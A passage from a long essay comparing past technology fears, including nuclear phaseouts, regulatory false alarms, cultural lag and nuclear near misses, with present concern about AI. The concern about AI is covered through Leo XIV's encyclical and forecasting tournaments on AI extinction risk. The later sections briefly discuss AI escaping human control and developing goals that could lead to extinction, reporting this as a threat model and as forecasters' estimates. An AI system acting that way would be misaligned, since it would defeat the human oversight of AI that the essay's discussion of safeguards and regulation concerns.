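The total came to about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it for deaths from air pollution. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* took its headline from this version. In the journal version, the economists lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. They still concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. In *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), the campaign group WePlanet estimates a higher toll of 24,000 early deaths by March 2026, or about 1,600 a year since Fukushima, though this covers reactors that closed after the economists' data ended.

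All these figures depend on what would have happened otherwise. An earlier government had already agreed to close the reactors by about 2022, and Merkel had only recently extended their lives, so after Fukushima her government was returning to an old plan. Supporters of the closures can also say that Germany should have shut its coal plants first, and that the anti-nuclear movement helped to win support for wind and solar power. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, replies that coal and imports replaced most of the lost electricity even after allowing for faster investment in renewables. He concedes that the benefits of avoiding accidents and storing less waste are hard to measure. It is still very hard to explain why a government worried about public health would close working reactors before coal plants.

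In Japan, the harm came partly from higher electricity prices after utilities shut down their reactors and burned imported fossil fuels instead. People used less heating, and Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) found that more of them died in very cold weather as a result. If the rest of the country resembled the places they studied, these deaths would outnumber those from the accident within four years. They attributed about 1,232 deaths to the evacuation and a projected 130 to radiation. The abstract of a later version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, repeats the finding about cold weather but omits the comparison with the accident.

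Moving frail people out of hospitals and nursing homes during the evacuation killed many more of them than radiation probably would have. But officials had to decide whether to evacuate before they knew how much radiation would escape, so their fear was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight.

### The largest estimate, and why to doubt it

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, tried to estimate the harm done across the world by the fear that followed Chernobyl. Using satellite measurements, they found that haze fell by more than 15% in the nearest city after a nuclear plant opened. They also estimated how many plants countries would have built if construction had continued on its earlier trend. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* reports their estimate as 389 more plants, each of which would have saved over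 800,000 years of life, for a total loss of 318 million years of life.

Makarin and his colleagues warn readers not to take this number literally, and the trend it relies on is its weakest part. American utilities had postponed 122 of 191 planned reactors by late 1975, more than three years before Three Mile Island, because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing slowly. Many reactors that opened in the early 1980s had been ordered a decade before. Construction would therefore have slowed even without Chernobyl, so fear does not account for all the missing plants.

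The same economists also studied who benefited from the fear. After Chernobyl, American fossil fuel companies gave more money to politicians, and the recipients voted against nuclear power more often. British members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions made more speeches against nuclear power, but not more about health in general. These are good examples of what Andreessen calls Bootleggers, since the coal industry profited from a fear that most of the public sincerely felt.

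Fear may also have made the remaining reactors less safe. Democracies built few new ones after 1986 and kept old ones running longer, and older reactors have more accidents.

Regulators often reason that missing a real danger is worse than restricting something harmless. According to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, this argument assumes, among other things, that people can remove a hazard without creating a serious new one. That assumption did not hold in Germany while it burned coal in place of nuclear power.

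### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

One case of each mistake cannot show which is more common. The European Environment Agency published a volume on neglected warnings in 2001 and asked industry for examples of officials acting on a danger that did not exist. The editors received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner searched for such cases themselves in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the agency's 2013 volume. The precautionary principle is the idea that governments may act against a serious possible harm before it is proven.

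They updated a 2007 study that had collected 88 alleged false alarms, mostly from a few books by critics of regulation. A case counted as a false alarm only if officials had acted on it, for instance with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist. Only four cases met both conditions.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
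| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy had risks of its own | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were American decisions to vaccinate everyone against swine flu in 1976, to plant extra maize in 1971 in case a crop disease returned, and to hold back approval of food irradiation. The swine flu decision did the most harm. Twelve soldiers at an army base had fallen ill with a virus resembling the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918. About 40 million Americans received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and they stopped the programme because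 the disease was more common among vaccinated people.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between". Their table supports a weaker claim, that critics of regulation had chosen many bad examples. The 88 cases come from critics' complaints rather than a random sample of warnings, so the four false alarms among them don't show how often warnings are false. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise to 36, or 41%.

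The definition also leaves out some harmful fears. The fear that the MMR vaccine caused autism led many British parents to refuse it, but this fear does not count because no government banned the vaccine. A measles epidemic in and around Swansea in 2012 and 2013 spread largely among young people who had missed vaccination.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the original study treated uncertain risks as real. For example, regulators often assume the worst when they estimate how much of a chemical people will absorb, and he says the study treated such assumptions as measurements. The table lists monosodium glutamate as a real risk, though food regulators generally consider the flavouring safe. Hansen and Tickner admit that another team might sort the cases differently. Their chapter also argues for precaution, which the critics who supplied the cases opposed.

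They point to accidents, waste and the cost of construction, and conclude that critics who call the fear of nuclear power excessive have ignored some of the risks. But they never count the deaths from the coal that people burned instead, which are a large part of the critics' complaint.

Nearly all of the 88 cases concern food, drugs, chemicals or pollution. They give little guidance on how often people are wrong about weapons or software, and none on warnings of human extinction.

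### When people act on a warning

Hansen and Tickner's list includes the ozone layer because a 1994 book had called that danger exaggerated. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that Midgley had also helped to develop, would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987.

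The ozone layer has begun to recover. A presentation by the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that the Montreal Protocol will prevent about 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. There is good evidence that the danger was real, because scientists flew instruments through the Antarctic hole in 1987 and found the chlorine where theory predicted. Someone who knew only that the disaster never came might still take the warning for a false alarm.

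The year-2000 computer fault is harder to judge. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Businesses and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars checking and repairing them, and on 1 January very little went wrong.

Programmers who fixed the millennium bug say that their work prevented a disaster. Sceptics point out that some countries, such as Italy, prepared much less and also had no disaster. Defenders reply that those countries depended less on old computer systems and benefited from repairs by international software companies. Both sides are probably partly right. The fault was real, since it caused a hospital computer in Sheffield to miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. But Italy's experience suggests that much of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary, and that the predictions of collapsing power grids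 and banks were wrong.

### Telling good warnings from bad ones in advance

The people at the 1925 conference could not know what would happen, but they could see that Clark and Henderson had explained how the harm would come about, from the exhaust pipe to dust in the street to people's lungs. They also had some early evidence, although the workers who died had handled the concentrated additive, so their deaths did not prove that exhaust was dangerous. More relevant evidence came some months after the conference, when the committee found small amounts of lead stored in the bodies of some of the men it examined. This suggested that the process Henderson described might already have begun.

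A warning can have a stated mechanism and early evidence behind it and still be wrong. Saccharin gave rats bladder cancer, but the process responsible appears not to operate in people, which nobody knew in 1977. The flu experts had a plausible theory and cases among soldiers. Both warnings were reasonable at the time. One adviser in 1976 suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the virus spread. Officials thought distributing it would then take too long, but storing it would have avoided nearly all the harm.

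Leaded petrol went wrong mainly because critics had to prove it dangerous within a few months, while the companies controlled much of the research. Henderson would have required the manufacturers to prove it harmless. His rule works well when a cheap substitute exists, but no reactor could be proved harmless, and Germany's coal plants never had to meet that standard. A fairer rule would compare the new technology with whatever people would use instead, and require more proof of safety when a mistake would be hard to undo.

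People who argue that AI poses an existential risk do describe a mechanism. The early evidence for it is mixed, and is more like Clark's letter of 1922 than the deaths of 1924, because nobody has yet died as a result of an AI system escaping human control. People who find the absence of deaths reassuring are reasoning as Hayhurst did about his 27 months.

Nuclear power better supports the claim in Andreessen's manifesto that slowing down AI would cause deaths. If AI could speed up the discovery of medicines, a long delay might kill people who would never know that a drug could have saved them. Anyone who proposes a delay should take these deaths seriously and try to estimate their number. But extinction would be permanent, whereas Japan has restarted some of the reactors it shut down.

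## Nuclear weapons and the claim that power has outgrown human values

Midgley's team needed only a few years to find the lead additive for petrol, but American drivers could still legally buy leaded petrol seventy years after the 1925 conference on it. People who hold the lag concern think such delays are normal and become more dangerous as inventions become more powerful. The concern is older than nuclear weapons, but they made it famous because many of the scientists behind them thought the weapons could end civilisation.

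### Ogburn's cultural lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn described what he called "cultural lag" in a 1922 book. He distinguished material culture, such as machines, buildings and goods, from adaptive culture, the customs, laws and institutions that help people live with those things. The parts of a culture depend on one another, so a change in one calls for changes in others, but they change at different speeds. In modern times machines usually change first, and until laws and customs catch up, people live by rules that suited earlier machines.

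One of Ogburn's examples was forestry. American settlers cut down trees freely, which made sense when there were few people and vast woods. After the Civil War, railways and industry used up the forests much faster, but the old habit continued. A serious conservation movement began only around 1904. Ogburn put the delay at a quarter of a century or more.

He studied industrial accidents more closely. He cites an estimate that accidents at work killed 28,000 Americans in 1917. Under the older laws, injured workers usually had to sue their employers for compensation, which could take more than a year and use up much of the award in legal costs. Compensation laws made payment almost automatic and gave employers a reason to prevent accidents. Germany introduced such a scheme in 1884, but most American states passed these laws only in the 1910s.

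Ogburn gave several reasons for such delays. Most state legislatures met only every two years. Compensation cost employers money and mainly helped workers, who were only one group among many. People also grow attached to a constitution or a moral rule, but rarely to a steam engine. Meanwhile, inventions tend to come faster and faster. The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* explains that Ogburn thought of an invention as a new combination of existing things, so the more people have already invented, the more combinations they can try.

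This modest theory concerns a particular machine and a particular law, and it gives the delay in years. Ogburn warned that many proposed reforms are bad ideas, so the lack of a reform does not prove a lag. He also thought that lag was mainly a modern problem, because inventions in early times were too rare to cause much of it. On his account, the concern has little to do with premodern fears.

His book also raised a larger question. In *Social Change*, a 1924 review of the book, the psychologist Floyd Allport writes that its last part is about whether culture has moved too fast for humans' unchanging biological nature. Legislators can change laws that have fallen behind, but if human nature is behind, new laws may not be enough.

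### Daedalus and Icarus

In February 1923 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane read a paper about the future of science to the Heretics, a Cambridge society. In the published version, *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (1924), he predicted power from windmills and babies grown outside the womb, and remarked that every great invention from fire to flying had been "hailed as an insult to some god". Andreessen's essay, a century later, has a similar first premise, that every important technology has set off a panic.

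Haldane had fought in the First World War and did not think science was harmless. He hoped that applied science would magnify injustices until ordinary people found them unbearable and ended them. On this theory, technology advances first and causes human values to advance after it.

In *Icarus, or The Future of Science*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1924) replied that science gives people more power to get what they want without improving what they want. He compared people to dogs, which overeat when food is easy to get because they have inherited the fierce appetite that wolves need when food is hard to find. People have inherited instincts for power and rivalry, and Russell thought that industry had made these far easier to indulge. He considered too much fighting a serious danger, unlike too much eating.

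Russell also argued that science gives the extra power mainly to large organisations. Railways, telegraphs and newspapers let a few people direct millions, and most of those organisations were national. Their leaders, he thought, cared more about beating rivals than about getting rich, as a football team wants to win and not just to see as many goals as possible. If so, better science would equip these rivals better, and he concluded that "Science is no substitute for virtue".

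Russell did not blame reason itself. He wrote that intelligence would be enough to make the world "almost a paradise" if people really acted in the way most likely to achieve their ends, because what is good for one person in the long run is usually good for others. But people who want to hurt someone persuade themselves that doing so is in their own interest. He joked that physiologists could save the world by injecting its rulers with kindness, but noted that the physiologists would have to be kind already to want to do it. The idea anticipated later proposals for moral enhancement.

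His forecasts were partly right. He thought scientific civilisation could survive only under a world government, probably one that a single country such as the United States would impose by force. No such government exists. But he was right that rival nations would use industry to fight on a larger scale. The Second World War began fifteen years after *Icarus* and killed tens of millions of people.

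### The physicists who gave the warning

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from the atom was talking "moonshine". The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall this dismissal. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany after Hitler came to power, was in London when he read about the speech, and it annoyed him. Soon afterwards, by his own account, he saw how Rutherford might be wrong.

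Szilard's idea concerned neutrons, particles that can easily enter the core of an atom because they have no electric charge. If an atom that absorbed one neutron split and released two, those two could split two more atoms, which would release four neutrons, and so on. After 80 doublings, which could take less than a millionth of a second, the reaction would have split about as many atoms as half a kilogram of uranium contains.

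Szilard did not yet know of an element that behaved this way, but he applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He had recently read a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells in which countries fight a war with atomic bombs. The story may have helped him recognise the danger early, but he took the danger seriously because of the physics.

Chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938. Szilard then helped write Albert Einstein's letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb, and he worked on the American bomb project. Germany surrendered in 1945 without a bomb, and Szilard tried to stop the United States from using its own on Japanese cities.

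In June 1945 he was one of seven scientists in Chicago who signed a report to the Secretary of War, known as the Franck Report after the group's chairman, the physicist James Franck. The report argued that Soviet physicists could repeat the American work within a few years, however well the United States kept its secrets, and that science could offer no good defence against the bomb. Only an international agreement could protect anyone, it said, and a surprise attack would destroy the trust such an agreement needed. It therefore proposed showing the bomb to the world first, in a desert or on a barren island.

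Four senior scientists advising the government answered that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, with some help from spies. By then, the arms race that the report had predicted was under way.

Einstein joined a committee that raised money to educate the public. In a telegram of May 1946, he wrote that the power of the atom had "changed everything save our modes of thinking" and that the world was drifting towards catastrophe. Like Russell, he thought the remedy was world government.

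These people understood nuclear technology better than almost anyone, and several had helped to create it. Most wanted nuclear research to continue, and they could explain how the harm would come about and what might prevent it. Experts can be wrong, as Rutherford was, but their alarm clearly did not come from ignorance, and it is hard to attribute it to an inherited fear of inventions.

However, physicists are not experts on what governments will do, and their political forecasts were less accurate than their technical ones. In 1960 C. P. Snow, a novelist who had trained as a physicist, told a meeting of American scientists that some bombs would certainly go off within ten years unless countries agreed to restrict them. Governments agreed only to a partial test ban in 1963, the arms race went on, and more countries acquired the bomb, but nobody used one in war.

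### Anders, King and the limits of feeling

The German philosopher Günther Anders explained the danger differently. In a 1956 book about what he called the obsolescence of human beings, he described a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine. A few people can now cause a hundred thousand deaths in an afternoon, but nobody can picture that many or grieve a hundred thousand times as much as they would for one. Anders concluded that people fear the bomb far too little, and he wanted them to learn to fear it more, which is nearly the opposite of Andreessen's advice.

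Some experimental evidence supports Anders's gap. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and his colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Those told that 2,000 birds were at stake offered $80 on average, compared with $78 for 20,000 birds and $88 for 200,000. Feelings evidently do not grow in proportion to numbers. But people can act sensibly on numbers they cannot feel, as engineers do when they calculate how much weight a bridge must carry. The gap is therefore more dangerous when a decision depends on one person's feelings than when an institution requires someone to do the calculations.

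Martin Luther King gave the best-known moral version of this claim in his Nobel lecture of December 1964. He said that people had learned to fly like birds and swim like fish but had not learned "the simple art of living together as brothers". He applied this to racial injustice, poverty and war, and said that richer societies had become morally poorer. Protagoras's fable, in which skilled craftsmen nearly die out because they keep wronging one another, has much the same moral.

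Yet King was accepting the prize for one of the great moral successes of the century. Congress had passed the Civil Rights Act five months before, and he mentioned it in the lecture as a sign of progress. He thought values could improve quickly when people organised and took risks, but would not improve on their own.

### What is supposed to be lagging

By then, the concern that humanity lagged behind its technology had taken several forms. Ogburn thought laws and customs lagged, Russell thought kindness did, and Anders thought imagination did. Einstein's phrase "modes of thinking" was broad enough to cover all three. A treaty might address Ogburn's concern without addressing Anders's.

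Critics of Ogburn also objected that a lag is partly a matter of opinion. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of his theory's reception, many intellectuals liked "cultural lag" because it let them take sides on social questions while seeming to measure something objectively. The criticism is fair, because Ogburn could count the years before American states passed compensation laws, but he had to assume the laws were a good idea to call those years a lag. An employer who thought them unjust might have said that the states had acted too soon. The theory later lost favour, apart from a brief revival when atomic power arrived.

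A testable version of the claim that power has outgrown human values would name a dangerous power, the safeguard it needs, and the time between the arrival of the two. It would also distinguish a delay from a growing problem. Suppose that a dangerous new power appears every 25 years and that people take 25 years to bring each one under control. There will be about one uncontrolled power at any time. If new powers start to appear every five years and each still takes 25 years to control, there will be about five at once. The problem can therefore grow without any moral decline, but only if inventions speed up or safeguards slow down.

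One reasonable safeguard to choose for nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries promised not to acquire the bomb. It came into force in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima. That is about as long as the delay Ogburn described in protecting forests, so governments were no slower than usual. But while careless logging destroyed a great deal of timber and soil in the United States during that earlier delay, a nuclear war during this one could have killed hundreds of millions of people.

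The length of the lag depends on the choice of safeguard. The teleprinter hotline between Washington and Moscow opened 18 years after the first atomic bombs. Someone who thinks only complete disarmament would be enough will say the lag has not ended.

Safeguards sometimes come before a technology is widely used. In 1995, governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, which no army had yet used widely. Ogburn allowed for such cases but thought they required an unusual amount of planning and foresight.

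### Two near misses

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but several incidents came close enough to nuclear use to alarm historians. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. Its crew had been under water for many hours in terrible heat, breathing air with too much carbon dioxide, and had no contact with Moscow.

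Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, said decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. A more senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced. Other veterans have disputed parts of this account. Arkhipov himself placed the most dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft fired close to it and the captain took this for an attack. The details are uncertain, but the crew had a nuclear weapon, were exhausted, and had reason to believe they were under attack.

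The other incident happened on 26 September 1983, three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people. Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve many more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket engines.

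Petrov later said he had been far from certain. He could not have started a war himself, since that decision belonged to his superiors, who might also have waited for the radar. But they would have had only minutes to decide, at a time when Soviet leaders seriously feared a surprise attack.

### Whether people learned or were lucky

On a hopeful reading of this record, values and institutions caught up with the power of the weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. The hotline was a direct response to the confusion of the Cuban crisis, which fits Haldane's theory that people act once a danger becomes intolerable.

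There is also evidence that values changed. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan, although neither enemy could have retaliated with its own. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that leaders had come to believe that a decent country does not use the bomb. Military considerations also mattered, since there were few good targets and other nuclear powers might have become involved.

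Deterrence is another possible explanation for the peace between the superpowers. Each side knew that attacking would lead to its own destruction. If this prevented war, the peace does little to ease the lag concern, because leaders may have become more afraid without becoming wiser or kinder. Deterrence also did little to protect against accidents like the one Petrov faced, and it made them more dangerous by keeping missiles ready to launch.

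The pessimistic reading is that people were lucky. To judge how much we can learn from the long peace, we can assume that the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, which it surely is not, and calculate how likely the 81 years without one since 1945 would be.

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
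| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3% | 8% | 95% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

The record is good evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, and so against Snow's view that war was nearly certain within a decade. It is weak evidence for distinguishing a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%, yet a risk of 1% a year would make a nuclear war more likely than not within a century. The absence of nuclear war is therefore compatible with both readings, and choosing between them requires looking at how each near miss ended.

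Those cases give some support to both. In 1983 the Soviet Union had a second warning system, which gave no warning, and this helped Petrov decide correctly, so a safeguard worked. On B-59 the only safeguards left were the judgement and temper of a few officers, and Arkhipov happened to be on board because he was chief of staff of the submarine group. People did learn from their mistakes, as Andreessen says they should, but they could do so because none of the mistakes was as bad as it could have been.

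### From Guardini to Leo XIV

While physicists were warning about the bomb, Romano Guardini, a German priest and theologian, developed a Catholic version of the concern that human values lag behind power. He published *The End of the Modern World* in 1950 and *Power and Responsibility* in 1951. The Distributist Review's *The Power of Humility in the Technocratic Age* describes both books as products of the devastation of two world wars. Guardini thought modern people assumed every increase in power was progress, although nobody had taught them to use power well. He hoped for a new kind of person who would control their own power as well as nature.

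Pope Francis took up the idea in *Laudato si'*, his 2015 encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) about the environment. According to a talk for ISCAST, an Australian organisation concerned with Christianity and science, the encyclical cites Guardini's book eight times. In paragraph 105, Francis complains that people's sense of responsibility, values and conscience have not grown along with their technology. This is the broadest form of the lag concern, covering everything from pollution to weapons.

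Francis's successor, Leo XIV (2026), applies the claim to AI in *Magnifica Humanitas*, published on 25 May. He repeats Guardini's remark that people have "not been trained to use power well" and adds Pope Paul VI's 1970 warning that scientific and economic progress will in the end turn against people unless moral and social progress go with it. *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?*, in First Things, says that perhaps nothing captures the direction of the whole document better than this warning.

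The third chapter contrasts two biblical building projects: the Tower of Babel, built out of pride, and the walls of Jerusalem, which the people rebuilt together. Leo worries about what Francis called the technocratic paradigm, the habit of deciding what to do based only on efficiency, control and profit. ICLRS's *Building Babel or Rebuilding Jerusalem* (2026) explains that Leo sees this habit as the deeper problem behind any particular AI system. For instance, a hospital might start using software to save time and end up judging the quality of care by the time saved.

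Leo's account of the lag is more specific than Guardini's. He writes that technology often grows faster than "awareness, norms, safeguards and institutions", and he asks for strong laws, independent oversight and informed users. Most of that list fits Ogburn's account of the lag. Leo thinks that adopting AI more slowly may sometimes be necessary and denies that this means opposing progress.

He also says that in many cases a few companies, not governments, control the data and computers on which AI depends, and can set the terms on which everyone else takes part. When an AI system affects people's jobs or credit, he wants someone to be answerable for every stage of its design and use, so that the people it harms can challenge a decision. He asks for AI to be "disarmed", meaning taken out of the race for military and commercial dominance.

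On alignment, Leo partly agrees with Andreessen, who asks whose values a machine should have. Leo writes that "a more moral AI is not enough" if only a few people decide what counts as moral. Andreessen uses the question to argue against restrictions on AI, while Leo uses it to argue for public debate and for politics that can slow things down.

### Whether the encyclical argues from fear

In his encyclical, Leo tells Catholics "not to be afraid of the present challenges", calls innovation a way for people to take part in creation, and says that the real choice is not "between enthusiasm and fear". Some observers had expected him to attack technology instead, and Giraud recalls in *Beyond Anti-Modernism and Techno-Optimism* that critics were calling him an "anti-AI Pope" before the encyclical appeared. In National Catholic Register's *A Hopeful Document*, the commentator Carozza calls the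 encyclical "not a doomsaying one" because Leo insists that moral progress is possible.

Leo uses an ancient story, but only as an illustration, and his claim that unaccountable companies can shape people's opportunities does not depend on it. Some of his other premises, such as the belief that people find fulfilment through God's grace, will persuade only those who share his faith. Parts of his argument are therefore religious, but that does not make them fearful.

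Reviewers disagreed about whether Leo had worried about the right things. UnHerd's *Pope Leo's encyclical fails to tackle the AI threat* (2026) calls the document "timely, bold and extremely sensible" despite its headline, and welcomes a view of AI that does not come from the people selling it. In Harvard Divinity School's *HDS Professors Clooney, Zegarra Reflect on Pope Leo's AI Encyclical* (2026), the theologian Francis Clooney remarks that readers will learn little about AI itself from the encyclical. Leo would probably accept this, since he writes that he does not intend a comprehensive treatment and that any statement about AI may soon be out of date.

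The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom makes a more serious complaint in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*. He praises Leo for admitting that developers do not fully understand AI systems, which are "more 'cultivated' than 'built'", and for worrying about the concentration of power. But he finds it bizarre that such a wide-ranging document on AI never discusses whether a misaligned superintelligence could wipe out humanity.

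Haggstrom traces the omission to paragraph 99, where Leo writes that AI systems only imitate some functions of human intelligence and do not understand what they produce. Someone who believes this may easily assume that AI could never seriously rival people. Haggstrom objects that brains also consist of simple parts that understand nothing. He grants that a pope can consistently reply that people also have souls, though Haggstrom himself does not believe they do.

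Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the official launch, and Commonweal reports that many people took his speech as an answer to the same paragraph. Olah said that researchers had found evidence of introspection inside language models, and internal states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief. A state can functionally mirror fear, by affecting a system's behaviour as fear affects ours, without the system feeling anything.

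On this point Leo is surprisingly close to Andreessen, who also stresses that AI is not alive. Andreessen infers that AI cannot be dangerous in its own right, whereas Leo infers that people must keep responsibility for what it does. Neither conclusion deals with misalignment, since a chess program can pursue a goal without human experience or understanding. *Magnifica Humanitas* is a careful statement of the lag concern, but it does not answer whether people could lose control of AI.

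### A warning that is a century old

Russell wrote in 1924 that science threatened to destroy civilisation, and people have repeated this claim in every decade since. A critic may reasonably ask how long civilisation must survive before they drop the warning.

The answer depends on the kind of warning. A forecast that something will happen by a certain date fails when the date passes, as Snow's did. But someone who warns a family that their house stands on a flood plain can repeat the warning through fifty dry years and be right each time. The lag concern is mostly a warning of the second kind, about a risk people are living with, and the table above shows that a serious risk can last for decades without a disaster.

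This defence risks making the concern impossible to disprove, because a war would prove it right, a near miss would support it and a long peace would be put down to luck. People who hold the concern should say what would change their minds. Fewer false alarms, smaller arsenals and a shorter wait between an invention and its safeguards would all be evidence that institutions were catching up. Between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s, false alarms became less frequent and arsenals shrank, which should have made pessimists less worried. Leo thinks that governments have since moved away from disarmament. He points out that the major nuclear powers have not accepted the 2021 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and that new "tactical" weapons make the use of nuclear weapons seem less improbable.

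### Abolition and the pace of moral progress

The abolition of slavery is more direct evidence against the claim that values stay the same while technology advances. In 1787 twelve men founded a committee in London to campaign against the slave trade, which was legal, profitable and widely accepted. Parliament banned British ships from the trade twenty years later, and in 1833 it voted to end slavery in most of the empire. Steam engines and cotton mills were spreading in the same years, so moral and technical progress were both unusually fast.

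Human values have changed since the worry that they lag behind our power became popular. In *Icarus*, Russell called the use of sterilisation to reduce "imbecility" a "most desirable object", though he expected governments to abuse the power. Few people who share his worries about science would write that now.

Leo accepts the point. He calls abolition "a transformation of conscience" and lists it with the Red Cross, the United Nations and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as evidence that people can build institutions to limit the abuse of power. But he adds that such progress is usually slow and meets resistance. This evidence is compatible with the concern that values lag behind power, which requires only that values improve too slowly.

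The history of slavery also contains a lag. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a simple machine that separated cotton fibres from seeds, made growing cotton in the American South far more profitable. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost four million in 1860. Rising demand from British mills contributed, but the gin had greatly strengthened an institution that some Americans had expected to die out. The country abolished slavery only in 1865, after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people.

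Even the British abolition campaign, which was quick for a moral reform, took twenty years to end the slave trade and almost fifty to end slavery in most of the empire, whereas ChatGPT appeared only four years ago.

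## Forecasting studies on AI risk: is concern a failure of reasoning?

The examples of Szilard and Franck show that people can fear a technology and still reason about it very well, but they are too few to establish whether this is common. Andreessen's advice to "apply rationality instead" assumes that people who reasoned better would worry less about AI. Researchers have come close to testing this assumption by collecting probability estimates from people with good forecasting records and from experts on the dangers, then having the two groups debate.

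### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Superforecasters are people who did unusually well in earlier contests to predict near-term events. The experts typically studied threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war at universities, research labs or think tanks.

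Participants first made forecasts alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they then argued in online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members argued again and submitted new forecasts. The rules encouraged accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

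The median expert put the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki's page *Forecasting Research Institute*. Participants had hardly changed their minds after months of argument.

This result gives Andreessen's assumption some support, since the superforecasters, whose judgement was better tested, were much less worried. But they earned their reputations on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record of forecasting a century ahead.

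### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more time, in an adversarial collaboration, where people who disagree work together to find out why. Its researchers, including Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock, published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarizes them.

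The researchers recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. For eight weeks the two groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. They also looked for "cruxes", events, mostly before 2030, that would most change their minds about the rest of the century.

| Median answer | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
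|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

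Many participants said that something other than the arguments had led them to change their estimates. The researchers found moderate evidence that misunderstanding between the groups did not explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarize the other's case well. However, a reader who commented on the summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the concerned group's own first point, that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right".

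The groups also mostly agreed that very capable AI was coming. They disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would still be difficult for such a system, and how well society would respond.

The two groups disagreed because they had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were of little use for forecasting.

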